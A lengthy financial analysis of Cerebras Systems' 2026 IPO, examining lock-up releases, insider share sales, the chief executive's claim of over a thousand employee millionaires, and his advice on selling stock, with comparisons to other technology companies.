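August is a similar case. Cerebras published its second-quarter results on 12 August, and SiliconANGLE's *AI chipmaker Cerebras Systems' stock plunges, despite posting solid earnings and guidance* (2026) reported that the stock fell despite solid figures. It had closed at $262.06 and dropped roughly 14 per cent after hours. Primary Ignition's *A Cerebras Earnings Guidance Raise Can't Stop the Stock's 14% Slide* (2026) attributed the drop to the share release due two days later, but that is a guess, and a falling profit margin is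 another plausible reason. The stock seems to have recovered most of the loss by the close on 14 August, and it began the four-day fall of more than 17 per cent only after that. The timing of that second fall fits the lock-up explanation better.

The price also fell after the 14 October release, from $149.09 the day before to $122.45 by 19 October. But it rose after other releases. Outside holders and insiders could sell up to 27.7 million shares from 25 June, and the price rose over the following days. It was also higher on 21 September than on 31 August, despite two releases in between. The last release was the largest, yet the stock gained 12.7 per cent between 6 and 11 November.

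Investors had known the schedule since May, so they could sell before a release if they expected the price to fall. The extra supply may still have lowered the price over the whole period, but the release dates were a poor guide to the next price move for employees deciding when to sell.

### What insiders have sold

Directors and senior executives must report their trades publicly, but ordinary employees do not have to, so there is no similar record of their sales.

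The lock-up allowed sales to cover taxes, and the first sales by executives were of this kind. Lie sold 10,033 shares for $1.71 million on 25 June and 21,257 for $4.72 million on 18 August, according to Asianet Newsable. Mallick sold 38,889 shares for about $8.64 million to pay the tax on his RSUs. The chief accounting officer, Yagnesh Patel, made smaller sales, including one of 46 shares at $189.36 each on 25 June, according to InsiderTrades' *Insider Selling*.

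Much larger sales began on 20 August. Between then and 25 September, Feldman and Lie sold more than $240 million of stock under trading plans they had adopted shortly after the IPO. The gap of about three months between adopting the plans and starting these sales is consistent with the 90-day waiting period. On 20 August, Lie gave notice that he planned to sell 710,247 shares, worth over $153 million, which he had received in June when a performance-based award vested.

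The two men had adopted their plans in the spring, so the sales are weak evidence of how they saw the company's prospects in August or September. The timing was still favourable. Over roughly the 90 days to mid-November, insiders sold about 1.8 million shares for $368 million, or around $204 a share. That is more than an employee would have averaged by selling every portion as it became available, even though the executives had to wait until June for their first release.

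Board members also sold shares. Steven Vassallo sold 50,000 in August, about half the stake reported in the filing, according to InsiderTrades' *Cerebras Systems (NASDAQ:CBRS) Director Steven Vassallo Sells 50,000 Shares*. On 1 December, the day of the Nvidia announcement, Lior Susan sold 125,571 shares at an average of $121.11, for about $15.2 million. Lie sold another 60,000 that day at $115.87 under his trading plan, after selling in November at less than $100.

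Directors and executives face another limit, which still applies after the lock-up ends. In any three months, each can sell no more than the greater of 1 per cent of the Class A shares and the stock's average weekly trading volume. By early December, investors were trading almost 9 million Cerebras shares a day on average, so the limit was far above anything these insiders sold.

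## Do the company's filings support "more than a thousand"?

Cerebras's filings make a thousand millionaires plausible at the first-day closing price, but almost certainly only if Feldman was also counting former employees, because the company had far fewer than a thousand employees a few months before it went public. By November, when his claim became news, probably well under a thousand people still held a million dollars of its stock.

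### More millionaires than employees

In its IPO prospectus, Cerebras reported 708 employees at the end of 2025. Of these, 426 worked in the United States and the rest abroad, including in Canada and India. The company also used contractors and consultants.

Even if all 708 year-end employees became millionaires, including those who had started in December, "more than a thousand" would require at least 293 other people. Feldman's earlier figure of 800 was also higher than the year-end headcount.

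Hiring in early 2026 is unlikely to explain the gap. The company was growing, and Cerebras' *Form 10-Q* (2026) reports that first-quarter research and development spending was 43 per cent higher than a year earlier. But the workforce would have needed to grow by about the same percentage in just four and a half months to reach 1,000 by the IPO.

But new recruits had earned very little stock by then. Someone who joined in January had completed about four months of a typical 48-month award. That person would have needed an award of about 38,600 RSUs to have earned 3,215, which were worth $1 million at the first-day close. At the year-end value of $82.02 a share, that award was worth more than $3 million. Cerebras might offer that much to a senior executive, but it is unlikely to have offered it to 300 recruits.

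Hindustan Times wrote that more than 1,000 "employees" became millionaires after the company's stock market debut. That is almost certainly wrong if "employees" means people who worked there in May.

### Who owned the stock

The best evidence on individual holdings is the reoffer prospectus of 14 May, in which Cerebras registered employee shares for resale. It covers 1,251 people. Eight executives, co-founders and directors have their own entries, a footnote names another 557 people, and 686 are unnamed. They include current and former employees, directors and consultants.

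Cerebras had 708 employees at the end of 2025, so at least 543 of the 1,251 people did not work there then. A few may have joined in early 2026, but most were probably former employees or consultants.

The prospectus gives each group's beneficial ownership, the standard count in US filings. It includes shares a person already holds and shares they can get within 60 days by exercising options or when RSUs vest.

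| Group | People | Shares beneficially owned | Average per person | Shares registered for resale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual entries | 8 | 31,039,266 | 3,879,908 | 2,228,920 |
| Other named holders | 557 | 24,040,247 | 43,160 | 4,531,575 |
| Unnamed holders | 686 | 10,103,220 | 14,728 | 47,523 |

The eight people at the top own almost as much stock as the other 1,243 combined. According to the prospectus, Feldman's 10,074,456 shares are 4.5 per cent of the company, one percentage point less than Observer reported.

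The other 1,243 people beneficially owned about 34.1 million shares, worth $10.6 billion at the first-day close, more than ten times the $1 billion needed for a thousand millionaires. Even at the lowest closing price so far, $81.71 on 5 November, the shares would have been worth $2.8 billion. That is more than enough for a thousand millionaires, provided that a few people did not own most of the shares.

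### The 686 unnamed holders

The 686 unnamed people beneficially owned about 14,730 shares each on average, although Cerebras describes each of them as holding fewer than 1,000. At the first-day close, 14,730 shares were worth about $4.6 million. The group registered only 47,523 shares for resale, about 69 per person, worth roughly $21,500.

Options can produce a difference like this. Someone with 70 issued shares and 14,660 options they could exercise by 12 July would beneficially own 14,730 shares. Even if all 686 people had 999 issued shares each, they would hold only 685,314 in total. The other 9.4 million would have to be almost entirely options.

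But there probably weren't enough options for this. Cerebras reported that holders exercised about 1.1 million options for $5.2 million in the first quarter, which left at most 27.3 million outstanding. The people with individual entries had 5.9 million of these. If the 686 unnamed people had another 9.4 million, the 557 named holders could have had at most 12 million.

The percentages in the reoffer prospectus suggest that the 557 had more than that. Their 24 million shares would be 11 per cent of the 219.3 million outstanding, but Cerebras puts their stake at 10.2 per cent because it adds a holder's options to the total number of shares when calculating that holder's percentage. To get 10.2 per cent, the 557 would need about 16 million options and RSUs close to vesting. The stake of the 686 is 4.6 per cent, which is what 10.1 million already issued shares would represent.

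So most of what the 686 people own is probably shares after all. US rules let a company leave small outside holders unnamed in a reoffer prospectus, subject to a 1,000-share limit. Cerebras may have applied that limit only to the stock it was registering and ignored older shares that people could sell without registration.

The two groups also seem to have been earning new stock at very different rates. The registered shares include some RSUs due to vest just after the 60-day period. The holdings before and after the planned sales imply 370,680 of these RSUs for the 557 named people, about 665 each, but only 6,841 for the 686 unnamed people, about 10 each.

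Employees normally stop earning RSUs when they leave, so most of the 557 were probably still working at Cerebras in May, while most of the 686 had probably left. Even if everyone with a named or individual entry was a millionaire, at least 436 of the 686 unnamed people would also have to be millionaires for the total to exceed a thousand, as Feldman claims. Many of those 436 would have to be former employees.

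### How much stock made someone a millionaire

The table shows how many shares or options a person needed to have a million dollars at each of four share prices. The option figures use the average exercise price of $4.97, and the last column applies an assumed tax rate of 46.9 per cent, the average withholding rate at the IPO. The November low comes from *Cerebras Aktie verliert fast 14 Prozent* and the December price from finanzen.at.

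| Share price | Shares for $1 million | Options for $1 million | Options for $1 million after tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| $311.07 (first-day close, 14 May) | 3,215 | 3,267 | About 6,150 |
| $185.00 (IPO price) | 5,406 | 5,555 | About 10,450 |
| $105.36 (4 December) | 9,492 | 9,962 | About 18,750 |
| $81.71 (lowest close, 5 November) | 12,239 | 13,032 | About 24,500 |

The average holding in each group was worth more than a million dollars before tax at every price in the table. At the first-day close, the average was about $13.4 million for the 557 named people and $4.6 million for the 686 unnamed people. At the November low, the averages were about $3.5 million and $1.2 million, or slightly less if the holdings were all options.

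The $1.2 million average is only slightly above a million dollars. In most companies, a few early or senior people own far more than their colleagues, which pulls the average above what a typical person has. If that was true of the 686, more than half of them probably had less than a million dollars at the low.

Tax makes a bigger difference than the exercise price. At the low, the $4.97 exercise price raised the number of options needed by only about 800, but tax nearly doubled that number. Someone with the unnamed group's average holding, all in options, would have kept about $2.4 million after tax at the first-day close and $600,000 at the low. Former employees who had owned shares for years would have kept more, because they would have paid the lower federal rate on long-term gains.

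### Could four in five people have passed a million?

If all the millionaires were among the 1,251 people covered by the reoffer prospectus, "more than a thousand" would mean that at least 80 per cent of those people were millionaires. The group averages can't show whether that many were.

In theory, the number of millionaires could have been as low as 23. The eight people with individual entries all owned far more than a million dollars' worth of stock. Each of the 1,243 people in the two larger groups owned less than 1 per cent of Cerebras (about 2.2 million shares). The totals would still add up if 11 of the 557 people in one group and four of the 686 in the other owned close to that limit, and everyone else owned just under a million dollars' worth. All 1,251 people could also have been millionaires, because a million dollars' worth for each person in the two larger groups would have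 taken only about an eighth of those groups' stock.

A company's stock awards are very unlikely to produce anything close to the low extreme. Even a modest option award was worth a million dollars at the first-day close. To reach that value, options awarded in early 2024 had to cover stock then worth only about $18,000. The amount was about $26,000 for options awarded in January 2022 and less than $8,000 for those awarded in 2019. Technology companies often give engineers much larger awards, and many people had probably received more than one.

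With thresholds this low, even junior staff and people with small awards could have become millionaires if they stayed long enough to earn the options and did not sell early.

The lock-up schedule allows a rough check on current employees. Their roughly 33 million eligible shares, including stock they would earn by 9 November, average about 47,000 for each of 708 people. The three co-founders who are not senior executives beneficially owned 12.5 million shares between them. If the total includes those shares, everyone else averaged about 29,000, nine times the number needed for a million dollars at the first-day close.

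Other facts suggest a lower number. About 40 per cent of employees worked outside the United States, and technology companies often give smaller awards in countries where pay is lower. Recent hires had mostly RSUs, few of which had vested. An employee who joined in February 2025 would have needed an award of about 10,300 RSUs, worth some $278,000 at the time, for the portion earned by the first-day close to be worth a million dollars.

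I expect most current employees who joined before 2025 passed a million dollars that day. The number of former employees who did is harder to estimate. People who stayed only a year or two earned less stock, and some of those who left must have decided not to pay to exercise their options.

### What the prospectus leaves out

The number of millionaires could be higher than a count of the people in the reoffer prospectus, because the prospectus omits some people with valuable holdings. People who held only options had no shares to register, so someone with 20,000 unexercised options, worth about $6 million at the first-day close, would not appear in it.

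There were probably few such people. Cerebras switched from options to RSUs in 2025, and an employee with RSUs about to vest would appear in the prospectus. People who leave a company usually have to exercise their options within a few months or lose them, so most former employees with a stake would own shares.

The prospectus may also omit some people who owned only older shares. It registered about 5.5 million issued shares, roughly half of the 10.8 million employee shares that Cerebras arranged to convert into the class that trades on Nasdaq.

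The ownership totals also leave out RSUs that were not due to vest within 60 days. That makes sense for a count of what people had earned by May, but employees have received more stock since. If the 557 named holders each kept earning about 665 RSUs a month, each had earned about 3,800 more by the November low. After tax withholding, each would have kept about 2,000 shares, worth about $165,000. That would have brought some people back above a million dollars, but it would not have made up for the fall in the share price.

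The ownership totals can also overstate people's holdings. People could generally exercise options before they vested, so the totals can include options that the holder would lose by resigning. The effect is probably modest, since even an option granted in December 2024, just before the switch to RSUs, was about a third vested by the IPO.

The same problem applies to shares that people bought by exercising options early, some of which were still vesting in 2026. Cerebras recorded $809,000 for those that vested in the first quarter, or about 160,000 shares at $4.97 each.

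Sales before the IPO can raise or lower the count. An employee who sold 10,000 shares in the December 2025 tender offer received $362,300 before tax. That person might have had too little stock left when trading began in May to count as a millionaire, but might qualify if Feldman included cash from earlier sales. Current and former employees also sold shares privately to existing investors in early 2026. The buyers paid $3.9 million more than the shares' estimated value, and Cerebras recorded the excess as employee pay.

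Sales after the IPO mattered even more. Mallick, the chief operating officer, sold 396,000 shares at $204.04 on 29 September for $80.8 million, according to MarketBeat. At the November low, they would have been worth $32.4 million. Both amounts are far above $1 million, but an employee with 6,000 shares could have fallen below that level by waiting. Selling them all at Mallick's price would have brought in $1.2 million before tax, while keeping them until the low would have left stock worth $490,000.

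### How many were still millionaires in November?

The filings alone cannot give a useful range for the November low. By the same reasoning, anywhere from 17 to all 1,251 people could still have had a million dollars of stock, assuming nobody had sold or received any since May.

Two further assumptions make a rough estimate possible. The first is that holdings within each group followed a lognormal distribution, in which most people own less than the average and a few own much more. Incomes roughly follow this pattern, except at the very top. The second is that one of Feldman's figures, either 800 or 1,000, was correct at the first-day close. That figure and the group averages determine how unequal the holdings must have been, and so how many people would drop below a million dollars at lower prices.

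| Millionaires at $311.07 (assumed) | At $185 | At $105.36 | At $81.71 | At $81.71, after 46.9 per cent tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 655 | 495 | 425 | 275 |
| 1,000 | 850 | 655 | 560 | 350 |

On these assumptions, a little over half of the original millionaires were still millionaires at the low, before tax. The estimate takes Feldman's figures as given, so it isn't evidence for either of them. It also leaves out everyone missing from the reoffer prospectus, and a different distribution would change the result.

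Both starting figures imply believable holdings. For 800 people to be millionaires, the median holding would be about 10,900 shares among the 557 named people and 3,700 among the 686 unnamed people. For 1,000, the medians would be about 18,900 and 6,500. The higher figure therefore requires stock to have been spread more evenly, particularly among people who had probably left.

The estimate also makes it unlikely that Feldman's number rose from 800 to 1,000 because more people had passed a million dollars. If there were 800 at the first-day close, there would have been only about 700 at the end of June, when the share price was $221. New RSUs would have added some people, but probably not 300. He may have started counting former employees or unearned stock, or the May figure may have been too low.

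People who sold each portion of their shares on release did better than the November columns suggest. A current employee who did this would have averaged about $186 a share, so about 5,400 shares would have brought in a million dollars before tax. About the same number was needed at the IPO price. If everyone had sold this way, roughly 650 to 850 people would have received a million dollars, or slightly fewer because former employees missed the high prices in May.

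## Is Feldman's advice to employees sound?

Feldman is right that employees should sell some of their stock, but "a little" is too little for someone whose wealth is almost all in Cerebras. His advice to leave the proceeds in cash for a while is also good and costs very little. Ignoring the share price is harder to recommend because, while it may keep people calm, it also makes it easier to put off selling.

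### What he told them

In the *Sourcery* interview, Feldman said employees had no reason to keep 95 or 99 per cent of their wealth in one stock, since professional investors don't. According to Hindustan Times, he added that selling some shares does not imply a judgment of the company.

Feldman also told employees not to hurry with the proceeds. Sudden wealth attracts offers from financial advisers, so he suggested a money market account, a type of bank savings account, while they work out what they want, according to NDTV. When he sold an earlier company, one of the first things he did was pay off his house.

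Feldman illustrated his advice about daily price moves with his experience at another company, where his wealth once changed in a single day by more than his father, a Stanford professor, had earned in his whole life. For a while his father phoned every day to ask why the stock was down, and Feldman had no answer. Burleigh doesn't name the company, but it may have been Riverstone Networks, which went public in the networking boom of 2000, according to Financial Express' *Who is Andrew Feldman?*

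Cerebras fell by $31.35 a share on its second day of trading, according to MarketBeat. That took about $316 million off the value of Feldman's 10 million shares. An employee with 10,000 shares would have lost $313,500 on paper.

### The odds on a single stock

The best evidence for diversifying comes from Hendrik Bessembinder, a finance professor at Arizona State University. In *One Hundred Years in the U.S. Stock Markets* (2026), he calculated the lifetime returns of 29,754 US stocks between 1926 and 2025, with dividends reinvested. The average return was 30,621 per cent, but the median stock lost 6.87 per cent, according to Hedge Fund Alpha. Morningstar's *Why Most Stocks Aren't Worth Owning* reports that only 41.17 per cent beat Treasury bills, which are short-term loans to the US government.

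Bessembinder also measured gains in dollars. As LeCompte explains, he took the increase in shareholders' wealth from each stock and subtracted what they would have earned in Treasury bills. Half of the $91 trillion total came from 46 stocks. *The last century was great for US stocks* (Morrow, 2026) reports that the whole stock market returned 10.1 per cent a year, against 3.3 per cent for Treasuries. Someone who sells Cerebras shares and buys a fund that tracks the whole market will own the next big winners without needing to identify them.

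The average and the median differ so much because a stock can lose at most 100 per cent, while its gains have no limit. Volatility widens the gap. Suppose a share is equally likely to rise 50 per cent or fall 40 per cent each year. Its expected return is 5 per cent a year, but one good year and one bad year leave the owner with a 10 per cent loss.

In the standard model of share prices, the median result after T years is the average multiplied by e^(−σ²T/2), where σ is the annual volatility. Cerebras assumed 59 per cent volatility when it valued its 2024 options. If its stock had the market's expected return of 10.1 per cent a year, $100,000 would grow to an average of $162,000 over five years, but the median would be $68,000. For a broad fund with the same expected return and 18 per cent volatility, the median would be about $149,000.

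Cerebras may be a better bet than the median stock in Bessembinder's data, which include thousands of small companies that soon failed. In an earlier, 2018 version of the study, he found that large companies beat Treasury bills more often than small ones. But Cerebras's stock has been more volatile than the company assumed. From 15 May to 12 June it moved by almost 7 per cent on an average day, based on figures from TickerLeague (2026).

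### How newly listed stocks have done

Shares in newly listed companies have tended to do worse than the market. Jay Ritter of the University of Florida keeps the standard statistics, updated in *Initial Public Offerings* (Ritter, 2025). The usual measure is the three-year return from the first-day closing price. Carson Group's *The Summer of Mega-IPOs* puts the average at 19.1 per cent, 20.5 percentage points behind the market. Baird counted roughly 10,000 IPOs, of which nearly 60 per cent returned nothing or lost money over three years.

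Cerebras's 68 per cent rise on its first day was unusually large. The average is just under 20 per cent, though in 1999 and 2000, at the height of the dot-com boom, it was 65 per cent. According to Baird, the IPOs of those two years then lost an average of 53 per cent over three years. Currency's *Mind the expectation gap* (2026), which is based on Ritter's data, reports that very large IPOs also tend to gain on the first day and lose money afterwards.

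This evidence gave employees a good reason to sell in May. It is a weaker reason to sell in December, because Cerebras's shares have already fallen 66 per cent from their first-day close. The studies measure returns from the first-day close, so they don't show what usually happens to a stock after it has fallen this far in seven months.

### When the employer is also the investment

An employee who holds Cerebras stock takes more risk than an outside investor, because a single event, such as OpenAI cutting its purchases, could lose them both savings and salary. Their unvested RSUs would also fall in value, and they would forfeit them if laid off.

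The energy company Enron is the standard warning. Its employees held more than half of their company retirement plan in Enron shares at the end of 2000. The company went bankrupt a year later and laid off thousands of employees.

Lisa Meulbroek estimated the cost of this risk in *Company Stock in Pension Plans* (2005). She compared an employee who kept a quarter of their wealth in company stock for ten years with an investor who took the same amount of risk through a diversified portfolio. She found that the stock was worth about 42 per cent less than its market price to the employee. Many Cerebras employees probably have far more than a quarter of their wealth in the company.

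Employees often fail to see the risk of holding their employer's stock. *Excessive Extrapolation and the Allocation of 401(k) Accounts to Company Stock* (2001), Shlomo Benartzi's study of retirement plans at large US companies, found that employees put about 40 per cent of the contributions they controlled into company stock where the shares had done best over the previous ten years, and about 10 per cent where they had done worst. The stocks that employees favoured did no better afterwards. In a survey he reports, only about one person in six thought their employer's stock was riskier than the market as a whole.

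Employees who sell their shares still have a stake in the company, because they keep receiving new stock. The reoffer prospectus implies that its 557 named holders were each earning about 665 RSUs a month, worth about $70,000 before tax at the 4 December price of $105.36. An employee could sell every old share and still gain a great deal if Cerebras's share price recovered.

### How much is "a little"?

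Employees who followed Feldman's reasoning would sell much more stock than his wording suggests. If someone has 99 per cent of their wealth in Cerebras and sells a tenth of the stock, they still have 89 per cent in Cerebras. To get down to 25 per cent, they would have to sell about three quarters of their shares, ignoring tax.

Professional investors, whom Feldman holds up as the example, go much further than that. A US mutual fund that calls itself diversified must keep at least three quarters of its assets in holdings where no one company makes up more than 5 per cent of the fund.

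Feldman's own sales have been closer to "a little". *Cerebras-Aktie mit 20 Prozent Minus* (2026) attributes late-summer sales worth over $240 million to him and Lie together. Even if Feldman had made all of them, they would have come to about an eighth of his holding. A founder has more reason to hold than an engineer does, because he has far more influence over the company and because large sales by a chief executive can alarm other investors.

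Still, a chief executive would normally prefer employees to keep their shares, because selling can lower the share price and make it easier for them to quit. Feldman had little to gain by telling them to sell, which makes this part of his advice more credible.

### The case for holding

Tax is a good reason for some employees to wait before selling, but not for those whose shares came from RSUs. They paid income tax when they received the shares, so they would owe almost no further tax if they sold immediately. Keeping the shares is financially much the same as receiving a cash bonus and using it to buy Cerebras stock.

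Employees with incentive stock options have more to gain from waiting, because it can get them the lower federal tax rate on long-term gains. But for someone with a very low exercise price, a fall in the share price of about 17 per cent, or about 20 per cent with Californian tax included, cancels the tax saving. Cerebras shares fell 17.7 per cent on 4 December, according to finanzen.at.

People who have owned their shares for years already qualify for the lower rate. Holding on only postpones the tax, which works like an interest-free loan from the government. The federal tax on selling $1 million of stock that cost almost nothing would be about $238,000. Delaying it for a year is worth roughly $10,000 at current interest rates, less than a typical one-day move in a $1 million Cerebras holding.

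Employees might also know something that outside investors don't. Steven Huddart and Mark Lang found some evidence for this in *Information Distribution Within Firms* (2003), which covers option exercises by more than 50,000 employees at seven companies. Heavy exercising tended to precede weaker share returns, and junior employees' exercises helped predict returns too. But Benartzi found no such foresight in retirement plans. And although employees can legally keep their shares because they expect good news, they can't sell because of important bad news that the public hasn't heard.

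The possible gains are the most tempting reason to hold. Powell points out in *Stock market concentration accelerated* that more than half of the $91 trillion in Bessembinder's study came in the last nine years, and someone who had kept most of their wealth in one of the winners would be very rich. They would also have needed to tolerate large losses. Amazon's shares lost more than 90 per cent in two years during the dot-com crash, according to Money Talks News' *Jeff Bezos on AI Bubbles*. In *46 firms accounted for half the wealth generated by the stock market*, Morrow (2026) quotes Bessembinder as saying investors should ask themselves, "Do I think I have the skill?" to pick such stocks in advance.

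Selling early has already cost some Cerebras employees money. Even after the autumn's fall, the share price on 4 December was almost three times what sellers received in the tender offer a year before.

### What 10,000 shares would have brought

Suppose a current employee had 10,000 vested shares when Cerebras went public. The shares were worth $3.11 million at the first-day close, but under the lock-up the employee could sell only 750 of them that day and 750 the next. Selling a third of the shares took until 19 August, and selling all of them took until 9 November.

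The stock closed at about $219 on 14 August, the date of the largest release before November. It rose 15.1 per cent to about $252 the following Monday, then fell 12.7 per cent on the Tuesday, according to Asianet Newsable's *CBRS Stock Plunges Amid Chipmaker’s New Launches* (2026). Replacing the earlier estimate of $253 with $219 lowers the average price received by an employee who sold every portion on its release date from about $186 to about $180 a share.

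The table adds the cash from sales to the value of any remaining shares. The last column shows the result if the stock returned to its first-day close. All amounts are before tax and exclude interest.

| What the employee sold | Cash from sales | Total at $81.71 (5 November) | Total at $105.36 (4 December) | Total if the price returned to $311.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | $0.82 million | $1.05 million | $3.11 million |
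| 1,500 shares in May | $0.44 million | $1.14 million | $1.34 million | $3.09 million |
| A third, as early as possible | $0.84 million | $1.39 million | $1.55 million | $2.92 million |
| Everything, as early as possible | $1.80 million | $1.77 million | $1.80 million | $1.80 million |
| Everything at the first-day close (impossible) | $3.11 million | $3.11 million | $3.11 million | $3.11 million |

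On 5 November, the employee selling everything still had 2,150 locked-up shares, so the total includes their value at the low. The last few sales might also have required a trading plan.

At the stock's low, the employee who sold a third had 70 per cent more than the one who sold nothing. If the price returned to $311.07, the employee who sold a third would have only 6 per cent less. Selling a third looks this good partly because the first sales were at such high prices. But the employee who did so would still have had plenty to gain if the stock had kept rising.

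Selling everything produced the best result, but only because the stock fell. The share price would have to reach about $180, 71 per cent above the 4 December close, for the employee who sold nothing to catch up.

Former employees did worse than current ones because they missed the May releases. A former employee with 10,000 shares who sold a third of them as soon as possible would have had about $1.2 million at the November low, compared with $1.39 million for a current employee.

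### Is it better not to look?

Feldman's advice to ignore daily prices resembles a well-known theory in behavioural economics. In *Myopic Loss Aversion and the Equity Premium Puzzle* (1995), Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler drew on earlier experiments in which a loss hurt people about 2.25 times as much as an equal gain pleased them. Stocks are more likely to fall over a day than over a year, so the more often people check prices, the more losses they see and the less attractive they find stocks. Using US returns from 1926 to 1990, they calculated that an investor who judged results about once a year would find stocks and bonds equally appealing, and that one who did so less often would prefer stocks.

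At Cerebras, for example, an employee with 10,000 shares gained about $330,000 on a Monday in mid-August and lost about $320,000 the next day. If they had checked the price only on the Friday before and on Tuesday evening, they would have seen a gain of about $10,000. If they had checked every day, the two days would have felt like a loss of about $390,000, based on the 2.25 ratio. They would also have learned little from the fall, since it came on the day Cerebras unveiled its new CS-4 computer.

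Thaler and three colleagues tested the theory in *The Effect of Myopia and Loss Aversion on Risk Taking* (1997). Students divided money between simulated stock and bond funds. Those who saw results for every simulated month ended with about 41 per cent in stocks, while those who saw only yearly results ended with about 70 per cent.

The effect may be weaker outside the laboratory. In *Does Aggregated Returns Disclosure Increase Portfolio Risk Taking?* (2017), John Beshears and colleagues had people invest in real funds for a year and found that showing them returns less often did not lead them to put more in stocks.

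Even if the effect is real, it doesn't obviously help Cerebras employees. The students who checked frequently earned less because they held too little of a diversified stock fund, whereas Cerebras employees hold too much of one stock. If they stop checking, they may feel better about a risk they ought to reduce.

Watching the price can also lead people to wait for an old high to return. In *Psychological Factors and Stock Option Exercise* (1999), Chip Heath, Huddart and Lang used the same records of 50,000 employees and found that they exercised about twice as many options when the share price was above its high for the previous year. A Cerebras employee waiting for the stock to pass its first-day close would still be waiting in December.

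An employee would do better to decide in advance how much to sell on each date and have a broker carry out the plan. The employee can then ignore the daily price without putting off the sales. Feldman sells some of his own shares this way, and his advice would have been more useful if he had recommended it.

### Doing nothing with the cash

The employee who sold a third of 10,000 shares raised about $844,000 before tax. Morrow's figures put the average annual return on stocks 6.8 points above that on Treasury bills, so keeping the money in bills for six months would cost roughly $29,000 if stocks earned their historical average. That is a reasonable price for avoiding a bad decision. It is also about half of what $844,000 of Cerebras stock gained or lost on an average day in its first month.

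Waiting to invest usually lowers returns, though. In *Dollar-Cost Averaging Just Means Taking Risk Later* (2012), the fund company Vanguard found that investing a lump sum at once beat spreading it over a year about two thirds of the time. An employee who has a sensible plan gains little by delaying it. Many won't have one yet, however, and investing in haste has gone badly recently. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, had its worst November since 2008 this year, according to Money Talks News' *Warren Buffett’s Plan for His Wife*.

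The employee will owe some of the cash in tax. If the $844,000 came from old shares that cost $4.97 each, the federal tax could be nearly $200,000, and brokers don't normally withhold tax on such gains. Someone who put all the money into stocks might have to sell at a loss to pay the tax.

An ordinary money market account also has an insurance limit. US deposit insurance covers $250,000 per person at each bank for each type of account, so $844,000 in one account would be mostly uninsured. Treasury bills avoid this problem, and three-month bills yielded 4.32 per cent on 30 November. For people who have already cashed out of a company, The Big Picture's *T-Bills and Chill?* (2026) favours municipal bonds, whose interest is usually free of federal income tax. At the top federal tax rate on interest, 40.8 per cent, a 4.32 per cent yield is about 2.6 per cent after tax, so a municipal bond has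 to yield more than that to be the better choice.

The same calculation supports Feldman's decision to pay off his house. Repaying a mortgage saves its full interest rate with no risk, and even a 3 per cent mortgage costs more than Treasury bills earn after tax, unless the owner can deduct the interest. But repayment ties up the money in the house, and an employee who loses a job at Cerebras may need cash more than a smaller debt.

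## How does this compare with other technology companies, and what tends to follow?

A thousand millionaires would be modest for Microsoft or Anthropic but remarkable for a company that had 708 employees a few months before its IPO. Most counts at other technology companies come from analysts and journalists rather than a chief executive, and none exceeds the company's headcount. Research on earlier IPOs suggests that Cerebras will lose some of its more enterprising staff to start-ups, though probably only a small share of them.

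### Microsoft and Google

Microsoft went public in 1986, and its employees grew rich gradually as the stock climbed. In 1992 a Wall Street research firm estimated that at least 2,200 people at the company's headquarters, nearly one in five, were millionaires, according to Tech Insider's *Microsoft's Unlikely Millionaires*, a copy of a press article from that year. NCEO's *Microsoft Options Plan Creates Employee Millionaires* gives a later estimate of at least 2,000 of 18,000 employees, or 11 per cent. Microsoft reached that headcount in the mid-1990s, when its shares were worth far more than in 1992, so the number of millionaires had probably risen despite the lower estimate. Both figures are estimated minimums, not actual counts.

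About a third of Microsoft's 30,000 employees were millionaires by July 1999, according to an article quoted in *How Microsoft's Brain Drain is Bleeding the Company* (Webster, 1999). Richard Conway, an economist Microsoft had hired to study its effect on Washington State, called it "reasonable to assume" that the company had created a similar number, about 10,000, by 2000, according to a *New York Times* article quoted on the blog Memex.

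Microsoft had nearly 40,000 employees that year, according to its *Letter to Shareholders* (2000). Conway was estimating how many people had ever become rich from Microsoft stock, and many of them had left, so we can't conclude that a quarter of the employees were millionaires. Some of Feldman's thousand had probably left Cerebras too.

Google's employees got rich much faster. In October 2004, two months after the company's IPO, 60 per cent of its 1,900 employees held options worth at least a million dollars. That figure comes from a Reuters article that prakslash summarised on the technology forum Slashdot, in *Google Faces Employee Retention Challenge*. It is equivalent to about 1,140 people, close to Feldman's number. But Fortune (2014) puts Google's headcount when it went public at 3,021, which would lower the share to 38 per cent. Google was hiring quickly, so the two headcounts may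 come from different months.

Three years later an estimated 1,000 people each had more than $5 million of Google stock, although Deseret News (2007) noted that nobody kept an official count.

### Facebook, Twitter and Nvidia

Facebook had about 3,500 employees when it went public in May 2012. The newsletter The Diff mentions "a few thousand millionaires" at the IPO, which would be most of the workforce, but only in a passing remark about house prices.

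Twitter listed the following year. PrivCo, a firm that researches private companies, reported that the IPO created 1,600 millionaires, according to *Cash to Spend* (Hartman-Glaser, Thibodeau and Yoshida, 2018). Twitter had about 2,300 employees, so roughly 70 per cent of them would have been millionaires if all 1,600 still worked there.

Nvidia differs in that it has been listed since 1999, and its employees' recent wealth came from the rise of a stock they could already sell. A popular claim that nearly 80 per cent of them are millionaires appears to come from an informal online poll. Respondents chose whether to take part and nobody checked their answers, so the result is weak evidence about the rest of the company's tens of thousands of employees.

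### Anthropic

The closest comparison in 2026 is Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November, five days before *Fortune* published Feldman's claim. The IPO raised $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

Reports of what Anthropic was worth that day conflict. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, reported that its value briefly passed $2 trillion and fell to $1.27 trillion by the close. That is a fall of more than a third, but the closing price of $97.17 was only 13 per cent below the opening price. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires* gives a closing value of about $1.75 trillion, counting employees' options and restricted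 shares. The $1.27 trillion figure evidently leaves them out, as the $67 billion figure for Cerebras did in May.

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September. Compton (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* that their stock was worth a combined $232 billion at the IPO price. That is an average of about $44 million each. Current Cerebras employees' eligible stock averaged about $8.6 million each at Cerebras's IPO price.

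Two firms have made very different estimates of how many Anthropic employees are millionaires. Hill, a marketplace for shares in private companies, puts the number at about 5,100, or 96 per cent of the staff, and estimates that up to 2,800 of them have more than $10 million. The research firm Sacra estimates that only about 2,800 current and former employees have at least $1 million.

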